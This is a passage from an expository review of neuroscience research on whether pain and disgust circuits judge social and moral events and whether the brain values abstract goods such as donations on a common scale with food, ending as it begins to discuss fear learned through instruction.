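The claim that pain and disgust circuits judge social and moral events has a strong form and a weaker one. In the strong form, the same cells signal how bad a burn is and how bad a snub is. In the weaker form, another system, mostly learned, judges the snub to be bad and then triggers part of the bodily reaction to pain or disgust, such as a wince or a turned stomach. Or perhaps the burn and the snub share only a word, and people call both painful because both are unpleasant.

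### When two experiences activate the same region

Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Two regions come up repeatedly in these studies. The *anterior insula* is a patch of cortex folded inward at the side of the brain, and the *dorsal anterior cingulate* is near the midline towards the front. Both are active when someone is in pain. Finding them active when someone is rejected would not be enough to show that rejection is a kind of pain, because different neurons in the same voxels could be responding.

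This is a *reverse inference* from activity in a brain region to a mental process, and it works only if the region does little else, which isn't true of these two. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which both regions were among the most frequently active across all kinds of tasks. Recordings from single cells in the dorsal cingulate show activity related to foraging, attention and expected reward, and only a small minority of its neurons respond to pain. The "pain" part of the region can become active even in people born unable to feel pain.

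Pattern analysis is a stricter test. Researchers train a program to find a weight $w_i$ for each voxel so that the weighted sum of activity, $\sum_i w_i a_i$, predicts how much pain a person reports. They apply the same weights to new people and new experiences. In an invented example, heat produces activity of 3 and 1 in a region's two voxels, and rejection produces 1 and 3. The region's average is 2 in both cases, so an ordinary analysis would find overlap. But with weights of +1 and −1, heat scores 2 and rejection scores −2.

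Krishnan and colleagues argue that a pattern of brain activity should count as representing pain only if it rises and falls with reported pain, does not respond to unpleasant experiences that are not painful, and works for several kinds of pain. Earlier patterns that seemed to be shared between one's own pain and other people's had also responded to disgust and unfairness, so they may have tracked unpleasantness in general.

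### Rejection

Naomi Eisenberger, Matthew Lieberman and Kipling Williams published the founding experiment in 2003. Thirteen people in a brain scanner played a computer game of catch with what they believed were two other players, who eventually stopped throwing them the ball. *Pain(less) cleansing* reports that the anterior cingulate was more active when people were excluded than when they were included, much as in studies of physical pain. People who reported more distress also had more cingulate activity, but thirteen is a small sample for a correlation. According to *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity*, a later meta-analysis of rejection studies confirmed the activity in the anterior insula but not in the dorsal cingulate, and found activity lower in the cingulate instead.

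In 2011, Ethan Kross and colleagues compared social rejection and physical pain more directly in 40 people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up. On some trials, they looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about the rejection. On others, they felt a painfully hot probe on the forearm. Both experiences activated areas that process the sensation of pain itself, including the secondary somatosensory cortex. This overlap is harder to explain as a response to unpleasantness alone.

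Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues used nearly the same design with 60 people in 2014, but analysed patterns of brain activity. One pattern distinguished painful heat from warmth in new people with 92 percent accuracy, and another distinguished former partners from friends with 80 percent accuracy. Each pattern performed at chance on the other task, and the two were uncorrelated even within the dorsal cingulate. This is strong evidence against the idea that rejection is simply pain with a different cause. Pain and rejection could still share some cells, because the scanner can't distinguish between neurons within a voxel.

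### Someone else's injury

Krishnan and colleagues made a similar comparison for other people's pain in 28 participants. In one condition, a device heated each participant's forearm or foot to 46, 47 or 48°C. In the other, participants saw pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies. Imagining the injuries this way should have made any shared circuits more likely to respond. Participants rated the two experiences as about equally intense.

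The researchers then applied a pattern that earlier studies had developed for bodily pain. Given two scans of the same person, one at high heat and one at low heat, it identified the high-heat scan every time. For pictures of more and less severe injuries, it was right 32 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A new pattern trained on the pictures was 100 percent accurate for pictures and 64 percent accurate for heat, which was not reliably above chance. The two sets of weights were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The bodily pattern relied on the insula, the dorsal cingulate and the somatosensory cortex. The pattern for others' pain relied on the amygdala and on regions that people use to think about other minds, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction.

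The new pattern was still 93 percent accurate when the researchers left out the visual cortex, which suggests it wasn't just detecting gory photographs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, also found similar patterns when people watched injuries to limbs and when they watched faces in pain, though the two look quite different. So the human brain seems to have a fairly consistent way of registering that someone else is hurt, and most of it lies outside the pattern for one's own pain.

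The evidence from rats is different, partly because researchers can record from their individual cells. Maria Carrillo and colleagues reported in 2019 that some neurons in the rat's anterior cingulate respond both when the rat is in pain and when it sees another rat get a shock. Most of these cells did not respond to a tone that the rat had learned to fear, so they were not just signalling alarm. In 2020, Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues gave rats two levers that delivered food. Once a rat preferred one lever, the researchers made it also shock a neighbouring rat. On average the rats then used that lever less, whether or not they knew the neighbour, although individuals varied a lot. They still used it less when it gave twice as much food as the other lever, but not when it gave three times as much. Inactivating the anterior cingulate with a drug reduced their reluctance.

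This is the best evidence for the strong form of reuse. The same cells respond to a rat's own pain and to another rat's, and the region that contains them affects what the rat chooses. Rats that had been shocked themselves were more reluctant to shock another rat, so their own experience of pain contributes something beyond a dislike of the squeals. That fits Heyes's view that animals catch others' feelings through signs that once accompanied their own. But the rats could hear the other animal in the next compartment, so this doesn't show that similar cells respond when a person reads about a defendant in the news.

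### Painkillers and empathy

If empathy depends on a person's own pain system, dulling that system should also reduce empathy. Markus Rütgen and colleagues in Vienna tested this in 2015 by giving people a placebo they believed was a strong painkiller. In an experiment with 102 participants, those who responded to the placebo felt less pain from electric shocks and reported less empathy when someone else received them. In a second experiment with 50 people, both effects disappeared when participants took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids.

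The result is harder to interpret because participants thought that they had taken a painkiller and that the other person had not, and they may have judged the other person's shocks by how mild their own felt. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) acknowledge this in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, and note that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and have yet to be replicated elsewhere. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), from the same laboratory, found no reduction specific to bodily sensation in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*. The placebo results therefore fit a shared sense of unpleasantness better than a shared sensation of pain.

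Braunstein and colleagues tried to prevent participants' beliefs about the drug from affecting the results. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and described both as a substance that improves brain scans. They expected naltrexone to increase pain, but people who took it rated their own shocks as slightly less painful (by 0.43 standard deviations) and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else being shocked (by 0.36). Their estimates of how much the other person was hurting did not change reliably, and neither did their tolerance of cold water. The brain scans were unusable because of a technical fault.

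Braunstein and colleagues take the drop in both ratings as support for a shared opioid mechanism. They argue that a sedative effect would also have lowered participants' estimates of the other person's pain. This argument is weak because those estimates concern someone else's pain, while both ratings that fell concern the participant's own discomfort. A drug that slightly dulled unpleasant feelings in general could lower both ratings without lowering the estimates, even if it did not act on anything specific to pain.

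In 2010, Nathan DeWall and colleagues gave 62 people paracetamol or a placebo every day for three weeks, and reports of hurt feelings declined in the paracetamol group. Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way found in 2016 that a single dose reduced empathy for other people's pain. But Way and two other colleagues found in 2015 that paracetamol weakened people's reactions to pleasant as well as unpleasant photographs, and Mischkowski, Crocker and Way found in 2019 that it reduced people's pleasure in others' good fortune. All three later studies involve Way, so they are not independent replications. Taken at face value, they suggest that paracetamol dulls feelings generally, which would make its effect on hurt feelings weak evidence that pain circuits judge social events.

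### Bad tastes and unfair offers

Studies of disgust often use the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject very unequal offers, although this costs them money. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that unfair offers activated the anterior insula, which *Shall I Show My Emotions?* describes as a region that also responds to disgusting smells and tastes. By the argument above, this overlap shows little on its own.

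In 2009, Hanah Chapman and colleagues recorded activity in the muscle that raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose while people drank unpleasant liquids, looked at disgusting pictures and played the ultimatum game. Strickland (2009) reported in *Moral Disgust May Have Evolved From the Response to Rotten Food* that unfair offers in the game produced the same expression as the tastes and pictures. The more unfair the offer, the more active the muscle was. But the muscle also contracts when people are in pain, so its activity alone can't identify the feeling as disgust.

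A brain pattern for disgust gives a better test. Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Rotten to the core*, trained one on 78 people who rated their disgust at pictures, and confirmed it in 30 others. The pattern also responded to nasty tastes in a group of 30 and to unfair offers in a group of 43. The offers ranged from an even split of 100 yuan to 2.5 yuan for the participant and 97.5 for the proposer. Gan and colleagues take this as support for an evolutionary sequence from bad tastes to disgust at bodily things and then to moral disgust.

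The result supports some reuse, and it is more convincing evidence than overlap in the insula. But a very unfair offer is also irritating and disappointing, and Gan and colleagues note that their patterns for disgust, fear and general negative feeling resemble one another when the experience is intense.

Hopp, Youk and colleagues later applied the same disgust pattern to moral judgements in *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*. They scanned 151 people in four groups while they read about moral violations and rated how wrong each was from 1 to 4. They then trained a new pattern to predict the ratings and compared it with the disgust pattern and an older pattern for negative feeling. The table shows how well each pattern's output correlated with the ratings.

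| Brain pattern | Wrongness of violations (range over four groups) | Negative feeling at pictures | Disgust at pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral wrongness | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Negative feeling | 0.16 to 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Disgust | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The disgust pattern hardly tracks wrongness. This could be partly because researchers trained it on pictures and then tested it on written stories, but the pattern for negative feeling also came from pictures and did better in every group. The disgust pattern succeeded only in distinguishing the violations that a person rated most wrong from those rated one step lower, with 73 to 87 percent accuracy. It was at chance for the milder steps. Disgust may arise only when people think something is outrageous, or the worst stories may contain more sickening details.

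In *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018) scanned 22 people and found evidence that the overlap in brain activity between ordinary and moral disgust came from disgusting details in the moral stories, not from the violations themselves. Many standard examples of immorality in this field involve incest, faeces or urine, which would disgust even someone with no moral views.

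Hopp and colleagues found that activity rose with wrongness in regions including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, which were also important in the pattern for other people's injuries. Activity in part of the right posterior insula fell as wrongness rose. Judging wrongness may therefore be more like registering a stranger's pain than either is like being burned.

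### Does feeling sick make people harsher?

Much of the excitement about moral disgust came from experiments on *incidental disgust*, which is disgust from a source unrelated to the act being judged. In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink. Those who had the bitter drink judged moral violations more harshly. If this effect were real, disgust would be an input to moral judgement.

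Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 experiments of this type and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced the estimate to −0.01. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the bitter-drink experiment in 11 laboratories with 1,137 participants. FORRT's replication database lists the result as a failed replication in its entry *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*. Some effects were opposite to the prediction, and every confidence interval included zero.

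Other experiments have also failed to find an effect. Those reported in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*, with 87 and 510 people, found substantial statistical evidence that disgust does not affect moral ratings of either neutral or wrong acts. *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust* reports a failed attempt to replicate a Japanese study in which people remembered something disgusting.

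Salvo and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2025 meta-analysis of 101 studies, which found that disgust goes with harsher moral judgement, by 0.40 standard deviations. But this figure mixes experiments with studies of how easily disgusted people are in general, and a correlation with a personality trait can't show that disgust causes harsher judgement. For disgust that people felt at the time, the effect was 0.30. It was 0.05 for dirty surroundings, zero for cleaning tasks and 0.41 for tastes, smells and other sensory stimuli. The meta-analysis covered only peer-reviewed studies up to October 2021, and it included the original bitter-drink study but not the replication in 11 laboratories. Landy and Goodwin's corrected estimate is probably closer to the truth for incidental disgust.

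The tendency of easily disgusted people to make harsher moral judgments is better established. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between sensitivity to disgust and moral condemnation. This could mean that disgust shapes moral views over years, which a sip of something bitter doesn't do. It could also mean that some people react strongly to everything, or that a strict upbringing teaches people both to be easily disgusted and to judge others harshly.

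When a bodily state changes moral judgements, the effect is often not specific to disgust. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences with a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. In a second experiment, the imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for violations of purity than for other violations, and the ice water did the opposite. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, found nearly the reverse in 36 students. The students condemned harmful acts, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more when exposed to a fishy smell than to a strawberry smell, but the smell made no difference to how they judged acts like drinking urine. The samples are small and the results inconsistent, so none of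 these patterns for particular kinds of violation is reliable yet.

### What ginger can and can't show

Incidental disgust may be the wrong thing to test. Someone who has just swallowed a bitter drink knows why her mouth tastes bad, so she has no reason to blame the person in the story. A more informative test would weaken the disgust that the act itself provokes and check whether people then judge the act less harshly.

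In 2019, Jessica Tracy, Conor Steckler and Gordon Heltzel gave people either ginger, which reduces nausea, or a placebo before showing them disgusting pictures or descriptions of moral violations. They reported that ginger made people less disgusted by moderately disgusting things and less severe about moderately serious violations of purity, but had no such effect in more extreme cases. The *Review of the gastric physiology of disgust*, however, describes no decrease in disgust at images of contamination compared with a sugar placebo. If ginger didn't reduce disgust at contamination, it is unclear what made the moral judgements less severe.

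Even if the effect is real, it is narrow, because ginger gave no comparable result for other kinds of wrongdoing. Purity violations usually involve bodies, food or sex, and nausea is a reasonable guide to those. The ginger result is therefore no reason to think that people use nausea to judge whether a trial was unfair.

### Does the reaction come before the judgement or after it?

There is better evidence that moral judgements affect the body. Salvo and colleagues found that moral violations increased disgust by 0.55 standard deviations across 78 studies, and the size of the effect did not depend on whether researchers used questionnaires, physiological recordings or behaviour. The effect was larger for sexual offences (0.80) than for social issues (0.43), and small and unreliable in studies from Asia (0.19). The physical measurements are more persuasive than the questionnaires, which are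 a poor guide here because English speakers also use "disgusted" to mean angry or disapproving.

Neuroscience News' *Moral Disgust Leaves Us With a 'Bad Taste'* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated the part of the motor cortex that controls the tongue and recorded how strongly the tongue muscles responded. The response was weaker after stories that participants strongly condemned, as it is after pictures of disgusting food. The response of a muscle elsewhere in the body did not change. In *Does inappropriate behavior hurt or stink?*, Sharvit, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people consider moral dilemmas and then exposed them to a disgusting smell or to equally unpleasant painful heat. The dilemmas strengthened the bodily and brain responses to the smell but not to the heat. A general increase in negative feeling should have strengthened both.

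Byrnes's visceral predictors would produce this direction of influence, since a news report could turn someone's stomach just as a friend's warning about a spider causes a flinch. On this account, a bitter drink doesn't alter the concepts that the predictors respond to, so there is no reason for it to change anyone's opinion of a trial. The failed replications therefore count against the idea that people judge moral wrongness by how their stomachs feel, but much less against the idea that learned predictors respond to the act itself.

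The strong form of reuse holds up best for physical harm to a nearby animal and for contamination, which are close to what the circuits evolved to detect. It holds up poorly for rejection and for wrongness in general, whose patterns in the human brain are mostly separate from those for pain and disgust. An unfair offer is somewhere in between. The reader probably has to understand that the offer is unjust before her stomach turns, so the bodily reaction can't be how she knows. The reaction might still help her keep caring about the injustice, because if it is actually unpleasant, it gives her other evaluators something to learn from each time she thinks about the case. Testing this would mean suppressing the reaction for weeks rather than one session, then checking whether people cared less about the injustice.

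## Does the brain value abstract goods on the same scale as food?

The news report about the verdict ends with a link to a fund for the defendant's appeal. If the reader gives $30, she will cook at home tonight instead of going out. Whatever made her care about the injustice, she has to weigh helping the appeal against a restaurant meal.

Many neuroscientists think the brain chooses by giving every option a number on one scale, called a *common currency*, and picking the option with the highest number. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls one argument for this view the "How else?" argument. If a person chooses among 100 kinds of goods, her brain would need 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 exchange rates to store how each trades against every other, but only 100 numbers to store one value per good. When she gets thirsty, her brain can raise the number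 for water instead of adjusting 99 rates. A common scale would be efficient, but the brain may have evolved a cruder method.

### What a common scale would look like in the brain

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) set out what the claim requires before arguing against it. Economic value must be a single number for an item's worth, in units that apply equally to food, water and free time. It must also be *cardinal*, meaning that a good has a value of its own, whatever else is on offer. An *ordinal* scale would only rank dinner above a donation, without showing by how much.

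Neuroscientists have looked for such a signal mostly in two neighbouring areas low at the front of the brain. The *orbitofrontal cortex* lies just above the eyes, and the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* is closer to the midline. Brain activity can rise with value without representing it, because many other things rise with value too. Rangel and Clithero, in *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, mention an experiment in which even the activity of neck and jaw muscles correlated with value, presumably because better offers caused more arousal or more preparation to move.

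Offering disgusting foods as well as tasty ones helps separate value from arousal. A value signal should be lowest for the worst food, while arousal should be high for both the best and the worst. When Litt and colleagues did this in 2011, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed value. Activity in the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate, which often appear in studies of pain, followed how strongly people liked or disliked the food. Activity in the ventral striatum partly followed each. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* reports the same contrast between the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum in 18 people.

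Surprise is another confound, because an unusually good offer is better than expected even before anyone chooses. In 2008, Hare and colleagues ran an unrelated money lottery alongside a food-buying task, so that surprise was no longer tied to the value of the food. Activity in the ventromedial cortex tracked the food's value, while activity in the striatum tracked the surprise.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

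In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between juices offered in varying amounts. Harvard's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains how such choices measure value. A monkey that prefers grape juice to apple juice may still take the grape only half the time when the choice is one unit of grape or three of apple. If value grows in proportion to amount, then

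$$v_{\text{grape}} = 3\, v_{\text{apple}}$$

and an offer of two units of grape against four of apple is a choice between 6 and 4.

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three groups of cells in that experiment. *Offer value* cells followed the value of one particular juice, and *taste* cells marked which juice the monkey had chosen. *Chosen value* cells followed the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was, so such a cell should respond about equally to two units of grape and six of apple. The cells' responses didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so they didn't simply reflect a planned eye movement.

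In later recordings, cells that tracked the value of apple juice did so regardless of which drink was the alternative. If each good has a fixed value, choices must be *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made intransitive choices between foods more often than matched controls.

Other recordings showed that cells in this area combine the amount of juice with its delay and the effort of getting it. Male macaques will give up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal cells reflected that trade-off too. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes a more demanding test, in which monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. A single neuron responded similarly to bundles the monkey liked equally, although they held different amounts of juice. These results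 are good evidence that some neurons combine several features of an offer into something like a value. However, innate circuits plausibly already detect juice and potential mates.

### Food, money and souvenirs

Chib and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, scanned people while they chose between a fixed reference item and various snacks, Caltech bookstore souvenirs and lotteries for money. Before the scan, participants bid in an auction where the best strategy was to bid exactly what an item was worth to them. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of all three kinds of goods. According to Rangel and Clithero, the location was the same whether the reference item was food, a souvenir or money, so participants probably weren't converting everything into dollars.

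In 2013, Bartra, McGuire and Kable pooled 206 imaging studies. According to the summary in *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI*, activity in the ventromedial cortex and the front of the ventral striatum reliably rose with the value of both money and primary rewards such as food. The anterior insula and anterior cingulate responded to both high and low value, much as in the experiment with disgusting foods. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* cites a meta-analysis in which the ventromedial cortex was the only region related to value for each type of reward separately. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) note in *Economic value in the Brain* that pooled studies use such different tasks and goods that the tasks themselves may influence which regions the results identify.

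No innate circuit detects money. People have to learn that a banknote is worth having, which is why psychologists call money a *secondary* reward. It is the best-documented case of something abstract activating the same value area as food. It is also an unusually easy case, because shoppers see every day how much food a given sum will buy, and many purchases end with something an innate circuit can detect. The success of the appeal, by contrast, would bring the reader no food.

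### Charity, approval and lives at risk

Studies of less tangible goods mostly find activity in the same brain areas. Rangel and Clithero report that activity in the ventromedial cortex also tracks value in social decisions, and their examples include a 2010 study of charitable giving by Hare and colleagues. In 2008, Keise Izuma and colleagues found that parts of the striatum were active both when people learned that others thought well of them and when they won money. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai include an experiment on hypothetical moral choices, in which people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue. That experiment also found value-related activity in the orbitofrontal cortex.

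The experiment on lives comes closest to showing how the brain judges an abstract good, since the participants had nothing to gain from the rescue. The approval result is weaker evidence for a common scale, because the striatum also responds to surprise and to anything that seems important, and learning what others think of us is often both.

A more specific prediction is that the signal follows the rate at which a person trades one good for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review sceptical of a common currency, describes an experiment in which people traded money for views of attractive faces. Activity at the back of the ventromedial area followed their exchange rate.

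*The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that activity in the ventromedial cortex, the striatum and the parietal cortex correlated with people's preferences across four categories of goods, including environmental public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. The correlation held when the researchers left out any one category, so no single category produced it. But it could also have held if one category had no value signal and the other three did. Testing whether the brain values environmental goods on the same scale as food therefore requires a separate result for the environmental goods.

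### Where the scale splits

Overlapping activity in brain scans is as ambiguous here as in the research on pain and rejection. To address this, researchers in a 2013 experiment scanned 13 people as they bid up to four euros for snacks, sums of money and trinkets. The researchers removed the overall rise in activity that accompanies value, then trained a program to distinguish high bids from low ones using only the remaining pattern.

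In the medial prefrontal cortex, a program trained on one category could classify bids in the others as high or low, in all six pairings of training and test category. We would expect this if the brain used a common scale, though high versus low is a coarse measure of value. In the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the patterns were specific to a category. The pattern for food was strongest towards the back and the one for trinkets towards the front, while money had no area of its own. A brain may well need both kinds of pattern. The value of salted peanuts depends on whether a person is thirsty, so the brain has to register that they are peanuts before assigning them a value.

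Some researchers see a broader gradient, with bodily rewards further back and abstract ones further forward. In 2010, Sescousse and colleagues found that erotic pictures activated the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex and monetary gains the front, and their later meta-analysis supported a similar arrangement. *Distributed Value Representation in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Intertemporal Choices* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2014) tested for a related gradient from immediate to delayed rewards by giving 28 people 256 choices between 25 to 100 yuan immediately and 38 to 150 yuan in 120 days. Activity in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the immediate sum, and activity just in front of it tracked the delayed one. The ventromedial cortex tracked the difference in value between the two options.

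The evidence for a gradient of abstractness is thin, because a trinket is no more abstract than a snack and both of Wang's options were money. If the gradient is real, it probably applies to the steps before the brain puts values on a common scale. The brain could represent a meal and a donation in different places and still compare them on one scale elsewhere.

### The case against economic value

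Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but they doubt that it usually does. Choosing between an orange and a car takes no calculation, since a thirsty person wants the orange and someone who needs to travel wants the car. When two options are nearly equal, people can pick at random or repeat what they did last time. People also spend far longer choosing a brand of tuna than the possible saving is worth, which would be odd if they weighed time and money on one scale.

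They point out that people can make many choices with simpler rules. Someone looking for an apartment can compare rents, then compare sizes if the rents are close, without ever combining the two. In experiments where people choose which information to uncover, they tend to check one attribute across all the options before moving to the next attribute. Computing a total for each option would instead mean finishing one option before starting another. People also give inconsistent answers about what something is worth, depending on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them.

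Hayden and Niv next consider evidence from neurons. In a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses seem to reflect a preference between the two rewards, which results from comparing them and so can't be the input to that comparison. When monkeys see two offers in turn, responses to the second reflect the difference between the two. Most cells in the area show no relation to value, and some of the value-related cells fire less as value rises. When an experiment uses only three or four rewards, the activity of cells that only identify each reward would sometimes correlate with value by chance.

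Another problem is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that affects choices will correlate with the inferred value. To show that a cell represents value, they would need a case where value and preference diverge, but they have no measure of value apart from preference. Hayden and Niv propose that if a cell represents value, its response to a new combination of two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should match its response to a picture that promises 0.2 ml. To their knowledge, nobody had run this test. Schultz's experiments with bundles come close, but they show that cells respond equally to equally preferred offers, which cells that follow preference would also do.

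They propose instead that the brain learns directly what to do. In an actor-critic system, the actor learns a tendency to take each action, which increases when the outcome is better than the critic predicted. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough learning, the actor's tendencies may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor then chooses one of the two best actions, but these numbers don't distinguish one drop from two, or show that the fourth action is as good as the third.

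An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in 2015 supports this account. People learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to choose the one from the losing pair, although it could only hurt them and the other could only help them. This makes sense if they had learned "choose this" and "avoid that" within each pair. If they had learned a fixed value for each option, they would have chosen correctly.

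### A map of the task

On another account, the orbitofrontal cortex holds a task map, which represents the situation a person or animal is in, including parts that aren't visible, and what is likely to follow. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, argue that the value hypothesis neglects the fact that animals can make simple value-based choices without this area if they have experienced the values directly. For an example of a hidden part of a situation, a diner may know that a restaurant's good cook is off on Mondays, which changes what dinner there is worth even though the menu doesn't show it. On this account, the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the information that it's Monday and the other cook is likely to be working, and its activity correlates with value because some situations are better than others.

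Lesion studies fit this account fairly well. Animals without the central orbitofrontal cortex keep their basic food preferences, but eating their fill of one food affects their next choices much less than usual. They seem to have trouble specifically with working out what a familiar food is worth in changed circumstances. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take the lesion results as proof that the area computes value, but if it were the brain's only source of value, ordinary preferences should suffer too.

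Interfering directly with the orbitofrontal cortex gives mixed results. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation in monkeys disrupted the comparison of juices without changing the value of either, which is hard to explain if the area only keeps track of the task. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off the lateral part in mice and made their choices between juices erratic. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no such effect for the medial part in rats. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that value signals also appear in the striatum and thalamus, where interference affects choices too. The human and monkey findings may concern different areas, because human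 scans often locate value nearer the midline than monkey recordings do, and there are few connections between the two regions.

Both accounts could be partly right. Whether a verdict is unjust depends heavily on facts that aren't visible, such as what the judge knew and ignored. Valuing it would therefore need something like a task map, whether or not the same neurons also assign it a number.

### The replies

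The changing responses that Tremblay and Schultz found may have a simpler explanation. Neurons can fire only so fast, and a person may choose between ice creams in the morning and cars in the afternoon. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how offer value cells adjust to the range of values available:

$$\text{response} \propto \frac{\text{value of the offer}}{\text{range of values on offer}}$$

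In an invented example, a cell can add up to 20 spikes per second to its resting rate. An offer worth 2 adds 10 spikes per second when values run from 0 to 4, but only 4 when they run from 0 to 10. In the experiments, changing the range didn't change the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage must correct for the change in firing. This answers the objection for cells that adapt to the range. Hayden and Niv know of this explanation but consider a code for relative preference simpler. However, the monkeys' preferences stayed stable and the firing of offer value cells didn't depend on the alternative juice, which both favour adaptation.

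Sripada replies to the rest of the critique mainly by broadening the common-currency view. An actor that stores only tendencies to act still learned them from a reward signal, and that signal had to combine food, safety and everything else on one scale. The common currency therefore operates during learning and may be absent when the choice is made. Hayden and Niv had already accepted that reinforcement learning requires some such scale for rewards, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they appear to.

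Sripada concedes that someone using a shortcut doesn't choose directly by value, but argues that people use value to select the shortcut. In one set of experiments, people did more effortful planning when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. A habit of trying harder for bigger prizes would not explain the difference between tasks.

Sripada also argues that inconsistent choices are compatible with a common scale. Suppose people are evenly split between a job candidate with a good personality and one with a good work ethic. Adding a third candidate who resembles the first takes support mostly from the first. In the model Sripada favours, attention moves between attributes while evidence for each candidate accumulates. When attention rests on personality, the two similar candidates share the advantage. The model reproduces the pattern even though it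 accumulates all the evidence on one scale. This is a fair reply, but it weakens an argument on his own side. If a common scale can produce inconsistent choices, consistent ones are weaker evidence for it than Padoa-Schioppa and Cai assume.

The brain seems likely to use some kind of common scale, at least for reward. There is good evidence that it uses one at the moment of choice for juice, snacks and money, and suggestive evidence that it does so for donations and lives.

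None of this explains how the appeal fund got its value. A scan might show that her ventromedial cortex responds more to the fund than to dinner, but the signal would look much the same whether the value came from her own memories of being blamed, from her parents' teaching or from picturing the cell. Other people's opinions can change such signals, and the brain can compute values for foods a person has never tasted. If she learned a policy of helping strangers rather than a value for it, something must still have rewarded her for helping, and that reward also needs explaining. Comparing the fund with dinner also doesn't check whether she has valued either correctly. If she overestimates the dinner, she will find out when she eats it, but she may give to the fund for years without any experience that would reveal a mistake.

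## Can people acquire values by being told or by watching others?

The reader's parents probably told her that punishing an innocent person is wrong long before she read about a trial, and she has seen other people get angry about such punishment. Some of the value she places on the appeal may have come from what her parents told her and how she saw others react.

Other people's words could change how a person evaluates something in two ways. They could supply a new label, so that an evaluator learns to respond to something it used to ignore. Or they could change only the person's world model. For example, once a woman believes that a prisoner was framed, she thinks of him as wronged and trapped, and evaluators that already respond to those thoughts now respond to him. Suppose she then learns that he was guilty. Her distress should disappear if it came only through her world model, but some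 of it may remain if an evaluator has learned something new.

Most experiments on this question study fear, because researchers can measure it through *skin conductance*, which rises when people sweat slightly from arousal.

### Fear of a square that never brings a shock

Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told people that one stimulus might come with an electric shock and that another was safe. The threatening stimulus was a blue square, and nobody ever received a shock, according to *Animal Models of Human Attitudes*, a chapter by Phelps and Banaji (2006). People's skin conductance still rose when they saw the square. *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001) reports that the left amygdala also became more active, especially in people with stronger skin responses.

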